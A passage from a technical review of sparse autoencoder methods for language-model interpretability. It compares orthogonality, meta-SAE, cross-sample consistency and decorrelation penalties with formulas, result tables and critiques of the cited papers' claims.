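$$g\big(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda)l_2\big) - \big[\lambda g(l_1) + (1-\lambda)g(l_2)\big].$$

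If we move the features partway from one token's values to the other's, the output should move the same fraction of the way. The loss therefore rewards a linear relationship between features and outputs. It does not directly reward features for affecting the output, since a feature with no effect also satisfies the condition.

In the English model, SAEs trained with this loss had features with the expected effects. For example, only a noun can follow an adjective in this language, and changing the adjective feature shifted the mixture of parts of speech accordingly. But as soon as the mixture changed significantly, the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply.

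The method found such features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and it did not work in the arithmetic language or in a language of matched brackets. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the preference for linear effects. The options for what follows an adjective are always the same, but the options after a noun depend on whether it is the subject or the object. To determine the noun's role, the model needs its attention layer, which combines information from earlier words in a strongly nonlinear way.

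## Penalising overlap between feature directions

Steering one feature may change other concepts because the feature's decoder direction contains part of their directions. Penalising overlap between decoder directions during training is meant to prevent this. It should also discourage absorption and composition, since both produce features with shared content. The penalty is convenient because it depends only on the decoder weights and needs no paraphrases or labels. However, training can reduce overlap without making features clearer, and some overlap may belong in an accurate dictionary.

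### How OrtSAE works

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add an orthogonality penalty to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE. At each training step, they divide the features at random into $K$ equal chunks $C_1, \dots, C_K$. For every feature, they find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any other direction in its chunk. The penalty is the average of the squares of these values:

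$$\mathcal{L}_{orth} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k}\Big(\max_{j \in C_k,\; j \neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

Suppose one chunk contains features for "red", with direction (1, 0), "square", with direction (0, 1), and "red square", with direction (0.71, 0.71). "Red" and "square" are each most similar to "red square", so the highest similarity for all three features is 0.71. Squaring this gives a penalty of 0.5. The penalty falls to zero if the SAE drops the composed feature and represents a red square with the other two. In the toy model of absorption, the absorbing solution's two directions also have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so its penalty would also be 0.5, compared with zero for the faithful solution. The penalty therefore favours the faithful solution, which the ordinary loss does not.

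Dividing the features into chunks keeps the computation manageable. Comparing every pair in a dictionary of 65,536 features would take about 4.3 billion cosine similarities per step, and doubling the dictionary would quadruple that number. Eight chunks of 8,192 features need about 540 million, and because the chunk size is fixed, this number grows linearly with the dictionary. Two overlapping features fall into the same chunk in only about one step in eight, but the random division changes every time, so the penalty eventually applies to them.

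To save more time, Korznikov and colleagues also tried computing the penalty only every fifth step, with five times the weight. Training then took 361 minutes with eight chunks and 340 with 64, compared with 325 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 373 for a Matryoshka SAE. Using 64 chunks added the least time, but smaller chunks are less effective at separating directions.

### What OrtSAE improved

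The main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features, 500 million training tokens and L0 values from 25 to 130. At an L0 of 70, Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption and a 15% lower composition rate than with BatchTopK. The composition rate is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE can explain.

The size of OrtSAE's reduction in absorption is uncertain. Its reported absorption rate is 0.17 lower than BatchTopK's, which would be a 65% reduction if the rate fell from about 0.26 to 0.09. But an experiment that varied the number of chunks, at the same layer and L0, gives OrtSAE rates of roughly 0.15 to 0.20. The results for layer 20, also at an L0 of 70, suggest a reduction of a little over half.

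| SAE, Gemma-2-2B layer 20 | Variance explained | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |

OrtSAE reconstructs the activation vectors almost as well as BatchTopK, but it removes far less absorption than the Matryoshka SAE. The order was the same at layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, where absorption was 0.148 for BatchTopK, 0.070 for OrtSAE and 0.022 for Matryoshka. OrtSAE reconstructs the vectors better than Matryoshka, but the difference may matter little in practice. When reconstructions replaced Gemma's activations at layer 12, the model's prediction loss was 2.5319 with OrtSAE and 2.5321 with Matryoshka, both at an L0 of 70.

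OrtSAE may leave some absorption because an absorbing feature can overlap very little with the general concept. For example, the "short" feature in Gemma Scope had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for the letter S. The penalty averages squared similarities, so an overlap of 0.12 contributes a value of only about 0.014, and it contributes nothing if the feature overlaps more with another direction in its chunk. The Matryoshka loss penalises the general feature's failure to fire, however small the overlap.

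OrtSAE scored about the same as the other designs on automated interpretation, sparse probing and *RAVEL*, which tests whether an intervention changes only one attribute. The *RAVEL* result matters most, because the main reason for wanting separate directions is to get separate effects. OrtSAE scored higher than BatchTopK on spurious correlation removal and slightly higher on targeted probe perturbation, but these gains are weak evidence because Chanin's audit found that both tests fail basic checks.

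### Measures that the penalty improves by construction

OrtSAE minimises almost the same quantity as the mean nearest-neighbour cosine, apart from the squaring and the division into chunks, so a low mean cosine is weak evidence about the features. Random directions correspond to no concepts, yet 65,536 of them in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space would have a mean nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.09, which is lower than OrtSAE's 0.112.

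The composition rate has the same weakness. The absorption rate is better evidence because it is based on the model's behaviour on a spelling task that is not used in training.

The abstract of *OrtSAE* also reports "9% more distinct features". This figure comes from comparing an OrtSAE with a BatchTopK SAE, where a feature counts as unique if its cosine similarity with every feature in the other dictionary is below 0.2. In the OrtSAE, 9% of features were unique, compared with 1.5% in the BatchTopK SAE, so the 9% is a share of the OrtSAE dictionary, not an increase over BatchTopK. The difference does not show that OrtSAE found more concepts, because nearly all the features in a random dictionary would also count as unique.

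### Penalising every pair of features

OrtSAE penalises each feature only for its closest neighbour, but a feature could also overlap slightly with thousands of others. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, penalise all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2} + \lambda\sum_{i<j}(d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

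For the three directions in the red-square example, the sum is $0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1$. To save computation, Miller and colleagues apply the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features at each step. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, any particular pair is sampled only about once in 4,100 steps.

They argue that the penalty makes the decomposition unique, so that only one sparse set of activations produces a given vector. The argument relies on a theorem from research on sparse coding. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. If a vector is an exact combination of $K$ features and

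$$K < \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big),$$

then no other combination of $K$ or fewer features produces the same vector. Suppose instead that two combinations did. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2K$ directions that adds up to zero. But when all the overlaps are this small, the directions are too close to perpendicular to cancel one another out.

In the red-square dictionary, $\mu$ is 0.71, so the right-hand side is 1.2 and the theorem guarantees uniqueness only when one feature is active. With two, uniqueness fails, because the vector (1, 1) equals both "red" plus "square" and 1.41 times "red square".

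The condition is hard to meet in a real SAE. Miller and colleagues use 20 active features, so every pair of directions must have a cosine similarity below $1/39 \approx 0.026$. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest similarity cannot be lower than about 0.020, so it would have to fall between these two values. In a random dictionary of this size, it would be about 0.13, and the theorem would then guarantee uniqueness for at most four active features. The penalty lowers the total overlap, but one pair of similar features among two billion is enough to break the condition. Uniqueness may still hold in that case, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

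Even if the condition held, the result would apply only to the activations for a given dictionary. It would not show that training finds the right dictionary, or that a second run would find the same one. The result also assumes that the features add up exactly to the vector, while an SAE reconstructs the vector with some error.

### Swapping names in maths problems

Miller and colleagues also argue that smaller overlaps make interventions cleaner. Increasing feature $l$ by $\alpha$ moves the reconstruction by $\alpha d_l$, which changes the reconstruction's dot product with another feature's direction $d_j$ by $\alpha\,(d_l \cdot d_j)$. This change is zero when the two directions are perpendicular.

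To test the idea, they took a public TopK SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and trained it further on maths word problems, using four penalty strengths, including zero. They then froze the decoder, inserted the SAE into Gemma so that all information passed through it, and fine-tuned the language model around it. Accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, was about the same at all four strengths.

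The experiment used 12 features for men's first names and 30 problems about men. Each test put one of the names into a problem, switched off its feature wherever the name appeared, and switched on the feature for another name. This gave $12 \times 11 \times 30 = 3{,}960$ combinations. In the paper's first version, the model used the new name 70.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 60.1% without a penalty. The model almost never used the old name with any of the four SAEs.

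This result shows that the penalty made the intended change more reliable, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty reduced side effects. The penalty made no significant difference to whether the model still solved the problem, which was the test for damage to the rest of its reasoning. In a smaller experiment with five animal features, accuracy after the swap was higher with the strongest penalty (72.5% compared with 62.8%), which fits the argument better.

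Miller and colleagues also measured interference more directly, by comparing words in the generated text and by comparing feature activations. For animals, the text measure improved from 0.761 to 0.819 (higher is better), but the confidence intervals for the feature measure overlapped. For places, the feature measure improved from 0.236 to 0.182 (lower is better), but the text measure did not improve.

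The results may not carry over to an SAE for an unmodified model, because Gemma had adapted to the SAE's directions. They also depend on a narrow kind of text. When Miller and colleagues tried Wikipedia articles, the model with the SAE often wrote false statements, while a model fine-tuned without an SAE did not. They suspect that Wikipedia contains more concepts than the dictionary has features. The strongest penalty makes such a shortage worse, since the SAE trained with it used about two thirds as many features as the SAE trained without a penalty.

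### Training a second autoencoder as a critic

A feature can be composed of several others without being very similar to any one of them. If a direction is an equal mixture of nine perpendicular directions, its cosine similarity with each is only 0.33. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, therefore penalises features that a meta-SAE can rebuild from a few shared directions. Leask and colleagues trained their meta-SAE after the main SAE was finished. Levinson trains the two together, alternating ten steps on the main SAE with five on the meta-SAE. If $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of direction $d_i$, the main SAE's loss includes the average over all features of

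$$p_i = \exp\Big(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

This penalty is 1 for a direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs perfectly and, with $\sigma^2 = 1$, 0.37 for a unit-length direction that it fails to reconstruct at all. Training moves each direction away from its current reconstruction, and the meta-SAE then adapts to the new directions.

The penalty does not distinguish a composed feature from its parts. Suppose the meta-SAE learns directions for "red" and "square". It can then rebuild the main SAE's "red square" feature, but it can rebuild the "red" and "square" features just as well, so all three have a penalty of 1. With a real dictionary, the meta-SAE is too small to learn every direction, and it will tend to learn those that many features share. The penalty may therefore penalise a useful general feature as well as the features that wrongly include its concept.

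Levinson tested the method on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 features in the main SAE and 1,800 in the meta-SAE. The main measure was the absolute correlation between whether one feature fires and whether another does, averaged over all pairs. The best of nine settings lowered it by 7.5%, from 0.00227 to about 0.00210, but raised the squared reconstruction error by 9.3%. However, four other SAEs trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215. Compared with these, the reduction is only about 2%, unless the measurements differed.

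Descriptions of the features also predicted their activations slightly better. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average fuzzing score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of features scored higher than their closest match in the ordinary SAE. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature for the word "cookies" split into features for food and for web browsers, which is the kind of separation the method is meant to produce. The other evidence from that model is preliminary, because the SAEs had not finished training when Levinson compared settings, and only one setting clearly improved the fuzzing score.

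### Right angles between encoder and decoder

The penalties so far compare decoder directions with each other. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, instead compare each feature's encoder vector $e_i$ with the decoder directions of the other features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{bi} = \frac{1}{m^2 - m}\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_{j \neq i}(e_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

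If this term is zero, one feature's activation would not affect another's score when the SAE is run on its own output. Muchane and colleagues use this penalty in a hierarchical SAE, where each of the $m$ general features has a small SAE that runs only when that general feature is active. For example, a general feature for marriage has narrower features for divorce and engagement. The penalty applies only to the general features.

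This condition, called bi-orthogonality, does not rule out absorption. In the toy model, the absorbing solution has encoder vectors $c_1 - c_2$ and $c_2$, and decoder directions $c_1$ and $c_1 + c_2$. The first encoder vector's dot product with the second decoder direction is $1 - 1 = 0$, and the second encoder vector's dot product with the first decoder direction is also 0. The penalty is therefore zero, as it is for the faithful solution, even though the two decoder directions overlap.

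The hierarchical SAE had less absorption than a TopK SAE, but the hierarchy rather than the penalty could explain this. Muchane and colleagues are unsure whether the penalty makes features easier to combine, as they intended. When they removed it in a small experiment and inspected the features by eye, they saw no loss of interpretability or hierarchy. They kept it because it reduced the number of features that never fire.

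The experiment is weak evidence about what a stronger penalty would do, because the term as written is tiny. If the typical dot product is 0.02 and there are 16,384 general features, the term is about one millionth before it is multiplied by a weight of 0.1.

### When concepts really do overlap

Related concepts may have overlapping directions in the language model itself, yet all of these methods treat overlap between features as a fault. Muchane and colleagues build on earlier work by Park and colleagues, who found that a model represents a narrow concept as the sum of a general concept and a remainder. For example, the direction for "corgi" is the direction for "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. If the two parts are perpendicular and equally long, "corgi" and "dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that features with similar directions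 tend to have similar meanings. They see this as a reason to push directions apart, but it could also mean that the overlap reflects real relationships between concepts.

Concepts can overlap without their feature directions overlapping. If the "dog" feature fires on every dog, the "corgi" feature has to add only what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, and that direction can be perpendicular to "dog". Korznikov and colleagues give an example consistent with this. A BatchTopK feature that fired only on the word "Queen" was close to a sum of two OrtSAE features, one for the word "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. Separating the shared part uses up more of the limited number of active features, since two must fire instead of one. Steering with the "corgi" feature alone also might not produce a corgi, because that feature does not include "dog".

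This reply is less convincing for concepts that lie on a curve. Suppose a language model arranges the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Neighbouring days are 51° apart, so their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and a dictionary with one feature per day has an OrtSAE penalty of 0.39. No general feature can remove this overlap, because all seven directions lie in one plane, and at most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other. Four features pointing up, down, left and right would have no penalty and could reconstruct every day with at most two active at a time, but none of them would represent a single day.

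A weak penalty might leave the features for days intact, because they need only one active feature per input. Explained variance can't show whether they survive, since the four features in the example also reconstruct the days perfectly. It therefore isn't enough that Korznikov and colleagues' OrtSAE explains only 0.7 percentage points less variance than BatchTopK at layer 20. A better test would be to train SAEs with and without the penalty on a concept known to be circular, and check whether each value keeps its own feature.

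Levinson accepts that too strong a penalty can separate directions whose overlap reflects real structure in the data. At the highest strength tested, with $\sigma^2 = 1$, reconstruction error rose by 19.6% and features fired together slightly more than without the penalty. Levinson also says that the effect grows steadily with the penalty's strength, but the paper's own results contradict this. Anyone who uses such a penalty therefore has to tune its strength, but cannot tell from reconstruction error or the overlap itself when the penalty has begun to distort real concepts.

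It is also uncertain whether a right angle in activation space means that two concepts are separate, because angles depend on the scale of each axis. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but doubling the first coordinate of each makes their cosine similarity 0.6. Muchane and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained on Gemma's unembedding matrix, which converts the model's final activation vector into a score for each possible next token. They found meaningful features only after whitening the matrix, or rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance. The result may not hold for the middle layers, where researchers usually train SAEs, but it shows that ordinary cosine similarity can be the wrong measure of whether concepts are related.

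## Penalising features that fire together or duplicate each other

OrtSAE compares features' decoder directions but not how often or how strongly the features fire. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds this information through a loss called cross-sample consistency regularization (C²R), which measures each feature's activations over a whole batch and is higher when two similar features together represent what one could represent alone. Other researchers penalise correlation between activations directly. The two approaches can conflict, because a feature that has been completely absorbed never fires alongside the one that absorbed it.

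### Why sparsity on each sample favours absorption

Jin and colleagues trace absorption and splitting to one cause: the usual sparsity rules judge each sample (one token's activation vector) separately. Their argument extends the earlier toy model to concepts of any strength. Suppose a general concept is present at strength $g$, and a more specific one adds a perpendicular component of strength $s$. A faithful SAE represents them with one feature at $g$ and another at $s$. Now let a share $\alpha$ of the general concept leak into the specific feature. If decoder directions have length one, the same vector needs these activations:

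$$\text{general: } (1-\alpha)\,g, \qquad \text{specific: } \sqrt{(\alpha g)^2 + s^2}.$$

The L1 cost is now lower than the original $g + s$, because the hypotenuse of a right triangle is shorter than the other two sides combined. As in the toy model, the cost is lowest when the general feature does not fire. Under TopK, only a complete leak frees a place for another feature.

Jin and colleagues say that L1 strictly favours splitting as well, but their proof requires $s > 0$. If two features with the same direction divide a concept's samples between them, the L1 penalty stays the same. This kind of duplication is still a problem, since nothing in the loss discourages it.

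### Adding up activations across a batch

C²R measures a feature's use by the square root of the sum of its squared activations over the batch. Suppose a concept appears at strength 1 on 100 samples. If one feature fires on all of them, the penalty is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. If two features fire on 50 each, the penalty is $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$. The L1 penalty is 100 in both cases.

Applied to every pair of features, this penalty would merge unrelated concepts. Jin and colleagues therefore pair each feature $i$ only with its nearest neighbour $j^*$, the feature with the most similar decoder direction, and weight the cost by the squared similarity:

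$$\mathcal{L}_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0, \cos(d_i, d_{j^*})\big)^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j^*}\|_2\big)$$

Here $Z_i$ lists feature $i$'s activations over the batch. The weight is zero for perpendicular directions. To save time, Jin and colleagues follow OrtSAE in splitting the features into random chunks of 8,192, and they compute the loss only every fifth step.

Each norm in the *C2R* penalty depends on one feature alone, so two features that fire on the same 50 samples receive the same penalty as two that fire on different ones. The abstract's description of this as penalising co-activation is therefore not quite right.

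Training can reduce the loss by rotating the two directions apart or by reducing activations. The less active feature's activations are reduced more strongly, because the gradient on an activation $z$ is proportional to $z/\|Z\|_2$. If one feature fires at strength 1 on 90 samples and its neighbour does so on 10, this ratio is about 0.11 for the first and 0.32 for the second. The more active feature therefore tends to take over. This is desirable when the rarer feature is a redundant copy, but it also tends to suppress a rare feature that has its own meaning and resembles a common one.

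Jin and colleagues say that C²R protects rare features because the pressure to turn directions apart grows with activation. That reasoning holds for the directions but not for the activations. They found no significant linear relation between a letter's frequency and how often its feature is absorbed, but they appear to have tested an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, so the result can't show how C²R affects rare features. The share of dead features rose from 0.06% with BatchTopK to 0.90% with C²R, still well below OrtSAE's 4.61%.

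### The leak that costs least

Jin and colleagues claim a conditional guarantee against splitting and absorption. To check it, let $A$ be the sum of $g^2$ over samples where the general concept occurs alone, $B$ the same sum over samples where both occur, and $C$ the sum of $s^2$. Without the similarity weight, the pair costs

$$P(\alpha) = \sqrt{A + (1-\alpha)^2 B} + \sqrt{\alpha^2 B + C}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

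$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 B + C}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{A + (1-\alpha)^2 B}}.$$

After squaring and cancelling, this becomes $\alpha^2 A = (1-\alpha)^2 C$, so the cost is lowest at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\sqrt{C}}{\sqrt{A} + \sqrt{C}}.$$

The norms therefore reduce a leak larger than $\alpha^*$ but increase a smaller one. The guarantee in *C2R* requires $\alpha \geq 1/(\sqrt{A/C} + 1)$, which is the same threshold. (The appendix gives this correctly, but the main text misprints it with the 1 inside the square root.) Jin and colleagues nevertheless describe the norms as pushing the leak towards zero.

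In practice the difference is often small. They report that 88.1% of absorbing pairs in their trained SAEs meet the condition and that the median of $A/C$ is 81.56, so $\alpha^*$ is about 0.10 and the general feature would still fire at 90% of its proper strength. The threshold is higher if the general concept rarely occurs alone. In the earlier toy model, 1,000 inputs contain about 200 with the general concept alone and 50 with both, all at strength 1, so $\alpha^*$ is one third.

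| Leak | L1 cost | Sum of the two norms | Norms times similarity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22.9 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 286 | 22.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 271 | 24.1 | 12.1 |

The last column shows why the complete loss can still work. When there is no leak, the two directions are perpendicular and the weight is zero, so the faithful solution incurs no penalty. But that result comes from penalising similar directions, as OrtSAE does, not from the argument about norms.

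One formula in *C2R* also contradicts its text. When the leak is zero, the specific feature's direction should be perpendicular to the general feature's, but the printed formula has its weights swapped and makes the two directions identical. This doesn't affect the threshold, which is derived from the activations rather than from this formula.

The weight offers less protection to distinct concepts whose directions overlap. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) works out when a similar penalty, summed over pairs of inputs and without the weight, makes merging pay. Take two directions of length one with cosine similarity $\rho$, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty. Two separate features reconstruct both inputs perfectly and cost $2\lambda$. One feature halfway between them leaves an error of $1 - \rho$ and costs $\lambda\sqrt{1+\rho}$. Merging is therefore cheaper when

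$$\lambda > \frac{1-\rho}{2 - \sqrt{1+\rho}}.$$

The threshold is 0.54 for a similarity of 0.6 and 0.16 for a similarity of 0.9. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions. They point out that over 99% of the dictionary stays in use, but this doesn't rule out merged features, because a feature that has merged two concepts is still in use.

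### Results on three language models

Jin and colleagues trained their main SAEs, which have 65,536 features, on layer 12 activations from Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. They also tested layer 20 of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives results with 100 active features, and the Gemma figures are averages of five training runs. The output score measures how well the SAE preserves the language model's predictions when its reconstruction replaces the model's activations. A score of 1 means the predictions do not change, and 0 means they degrade as much as they would if the activations were set to zero.

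| Model and SAE | Output score | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.9621 | 0.333 | 0.1908 |
| Gemma, OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 0.104 | 0.0819 |
| Gemma, C²R | 0.9628 | 0.099 | 0.0656 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 0.187 | 0.0360 |
| Qwen, BatchTopK | 0.9889 | 0.268 | 0.0074 |
| Qwen, OrtSAE | 0.9886 | 0.095 | 0.0034 |
| Qwen, C²R | 0.9874 | 0.068 | 0.0018 |
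| Qwen, Matryoshka | 0.9870 | 0.142 | 0.0032 |
| Llama, BatchTopK | 0.9860 | 0.333 | 0.1470 |
| Llama, OrtSAE | 0.9859 | 0.120 | 0.0979 |
| Llama, C²R | 0.9858 | 0.082 | 0.0410 |
| Llama, Matryoshka | 0.9853 | 0.180 | 0.0349 |

C²R cuts absorption by about two thirds or more on each model, although Qwen had almost none to begin with. It also lowers cosine similarity, which Jin and colleagues use to measure composition, but this is weaker evidence because the loss penalises cosine similarity directly.

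C²R's advantage over OrtSAE is less certain. On Gemma, the 95% confidence intervals for absorption overlap (0.0656 ± 0.0185 for C²R and 0.0819 ± 0.0203 for OrtSAE). C²R had less absorption in this and every other comparison, including those at another layer of Gemma and with other training data. But Jin and colleagues chose the strength of their own penalty from a sweep and report no such sweep for OrtSAE, so a better-tuned OrtSAE might have as little absorption as C²R.

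Matryoshka had less absorption than C²R on Gemma and Llama. *C2R* says C²R had the lowest absorption on both 8B models, but its own figures for Llama contradict this. Jin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka trades reconstruction quality for lower absorption, and it had the lowest output score on layer 12 of Gemma. At layer 20 of Gemma, however, the two methods had the same output score (0.9727) and Matryoshka still had less absorption (0.0205 against 0.0260). On Qwen, C²R lost nearly as much of the output score as Matryoshka.

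The evidence on feature splitting is limited. In Jin and colleagues' results on Gemma, the average number of features needed per first letter fell from 1.10 to 1.04, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Over 26 letters, an average of 1.04 means that one letter needed a second feature. On Qwen, all four methods scored the same.

C²R also scored about the same as BatchTopK on *RAVEL*, so reducing absorption did not give cleaner control over individual attributes. Interpretability scores hardly changed either. Spurious correlation removal rose from 0.035 to 0.105 and targeted probe perturbation from 0.005 to 0.023, but these are the two tests that failed basic checks in Chanin's audit. The gain in targeted probe perturbation is also much smaller than the noise Chanin measured.

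### What the ablations show

Jin and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and removed parts of the loss, again on layer 12 of Gemma.

| Version | Output score | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added loss | 0.9598 | 0.332 | 0.1985 | 0.92 |
| Strength 0.1 | 0.9629 | 0.294 | 0.1926 | 0.93 |
| Strength 1 | 0.9633 | 0.168 | 0.1349 | 0.94 |
| Strength 5 (standard) | 0.9629 | 0.099 | 0.0590 | 0.92 |
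| Strength 10 | 0.9521 | 0.078 | 0.0425 | 0.92 |
| All pairs, not only nearest neighbours | 0.9439 | 0.566 | 0.0255 | 0.95 |
| No similarity weight | 0.8439 | 0.433 | 0.0520 | 0.99 |

A stronger penalty reduces absorption further, but at strength 10 the output score falls below Matryoshka's and absorption is still higher. Without the similarity weight (last row), C²R had by far the worst reconstruction in the table, but also the highest interpretability score and much less absorption than the baseline. Someone comparing only interpretability and absorption would have chosen this dictionary despite its poor reconstruction.

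Testing the derivation above would require an ablation that keeps the similarity weight and drops the norms, but none does this. OrtSAE comes closest, since it penalises similar directions regardless of activations. In this set-up its absorption was 0.0606, almost the same as C²R's 0.0590. Adding C²R to OrtSAE lowered absorption to 0.0524. The norms may therefore help a little, but most of the improvement on Gemma probably comes from separating directions. C²R made a larger difference to a TopK SAE, lowering absorption from 0.2680 to 0.0752.

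### Penalising correlation between activations

Unlike C²R, a decorrelation loss measures whether features fire together, and it penalises the off-diagonal entries of their correlation matrix. But as the toy model showed, such a loss can reward absorption, which C²R is meant to remove.

Penalising correlation would also change little for most pairs of features. In the SAE that Levinson trained without a penalty, the average absolute correlation between two features' firing was only 0.002. Correlation between concepts doesn't always prevent an SAE from learning them, either. Chanin and colleagues found that their toy SAE learned correlated concepts when it had a feature for each.

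Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, nevertheless makes decorrelation one of the main parts of a training objective. The model has a single layer, $d = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, and no reconstruction loss. Oursland treats each output $d_j$ as a distance, so zero means that unit $j$ matches the input well. Training minimises

$$-\log\sum_j e^{-d_j} \;-\; \lambda_1\sum_j \log \mathrm{Var}(d_j) \;+\; \lambda_2\,\|\mathrm{Corr}(d) - I\|_F^2.$$

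The first term is low if at least one unit matches the input. The second penalises units whose output barely varies. The third is the sum of squared correlations between different units. It covers only linear correlation between pairs, although Oursland's label for it, "tc", might suggest total correlation, which measures all dependence among a set of variables.

Oursland trained 64 units with and without each term on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Redundancy is the unweighted value of the third term.

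| Terms used | Dead units | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 64 of 64 | |
| Matching and variance | 0 | 1,875 |
| All three | 0 | 29 |
| Variance and decorrelation | 0 | 28 |

Spread over all pairs, these redundancies correspond to typical correlations of about 0.68 without the decorrelation term and 0.08 with it. This drop shows that the optimisation worked, but it is expected because the test measures the same quantity that the loss term penalises. In a more independent test, a linear classifier identified digits with 93.4% accuracy from the model's outputs, compared with 90.3% for a standard SAE and about 92% for the raw pixels. The standard SAE was a weak baseline because half its units were active on each image.

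In Oursland's model, an output of zero means a good match. Only about 17 of the 64 outputs are above zero on an average image, so about 47 units match it. The softmax of the negative distances, which gives each unit's share of responsibility for an image, had an entropy of 3.85, which is what 47 units with equal shares would produce. Oursland calls the model sparse because few outputs are above zero, but that low count is not evidence that a few units explain each image.

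The Adam optimiser also reached a far lower loss than plain gradient descent without improving classification, which Oursland leaves unexplained. A likely reason is that the variance term falls as the outputs grow. Doubling every output lowers that term by $64 \times \ln 4 \approx 89$ without changing any correlation, and the matching term hardly rises as long as some outputs stay at zero.

The method would need changes before it could train a large SAE. A feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would not fire in about four fifths of 2,048-token batches. Its variance in those batches would be zero, which would make the second term infinite and the correlations undefined.

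### Decorrelation inside a language model

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, applied a decorrelation penalty to a language model's own activations, without training an SAE. They added it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one people preferred. GPT-3.5 judged the resulting models on toxicity, sycophancy and the reframing of negative thoughts. The penalty improved on plain DPO in all nine combinations of model and task. On toxicity, it raised the score from 44 to 56 for the Llama 2 7B base model but only from 56 to 57 for Llama 3 8B.

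Yan and colleagues use decorrelation as a proxy for monosemantic neurons, but the evidence here is much weaker. Their measure is one minus the cosine similarity between the activation vectors of different inputs, so it compares inputs rather than neurons. Suppose two inputs have the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The measure is then 1, its maximum for non-negative activations, even though the first two neurons always fire together, as do the last two.

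The study's mathematical link between the two properties also fails in general. It assumes that if $W^\top W$ is a diagonal matrix $D$ and $X^\top X = I$, then $X^\top D X = D$. But if $D$ has diagonal entries 1 and 3 and $X$ is a rotation by 45°, $X^\top D X$ has off-diagonal entries of size 1. The study also lists the words linked to the most prominent neurons in a model trained with the penalty. In the last layer these include "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked", but there is no such list for a model trained without the penalty. The study provides evidence that decorrelation can help preference training, but not that it gives each neuron a single meaning.

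### Dependence that correlation misses

Features can still depend on each other after a decorrelation loss has removed all correlation between them. In the earlier uncorrelated pair, for example, one feature took the values 0, 1 and 2, and the other was on only when the first was 1.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can detect this kind of dependence. It asks whether samples that are similar according to one variable also tend to be similar according to the other. A function called a kernel defines similarity for each variable, and fills the matrices $K$ and $L$ with the values for every pair of the $n$ samples. *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning* (2025) gives the estimate as

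$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

and normalises it by dividing by $\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)}$, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The choice of kernel matters. If both kernels are ordinary products, HSIC detects only covariance. If they are 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, the normalised HSIC in the example is 0.71.

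*Rectified LpJEPA* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) used HSIC to compare image networks trained with different losses. The paper's own loss rewards similar outputs for two distorted copies of an image and also compares the whole distribution of outputs with a target. In the target, the outputs are independent of each other, and each follows a Gaussian or similar distribution with negative values set to zero. To make the comparison computationally practical, the method projects both distributions onto random lines, sorts the projected values and penalises the differences.

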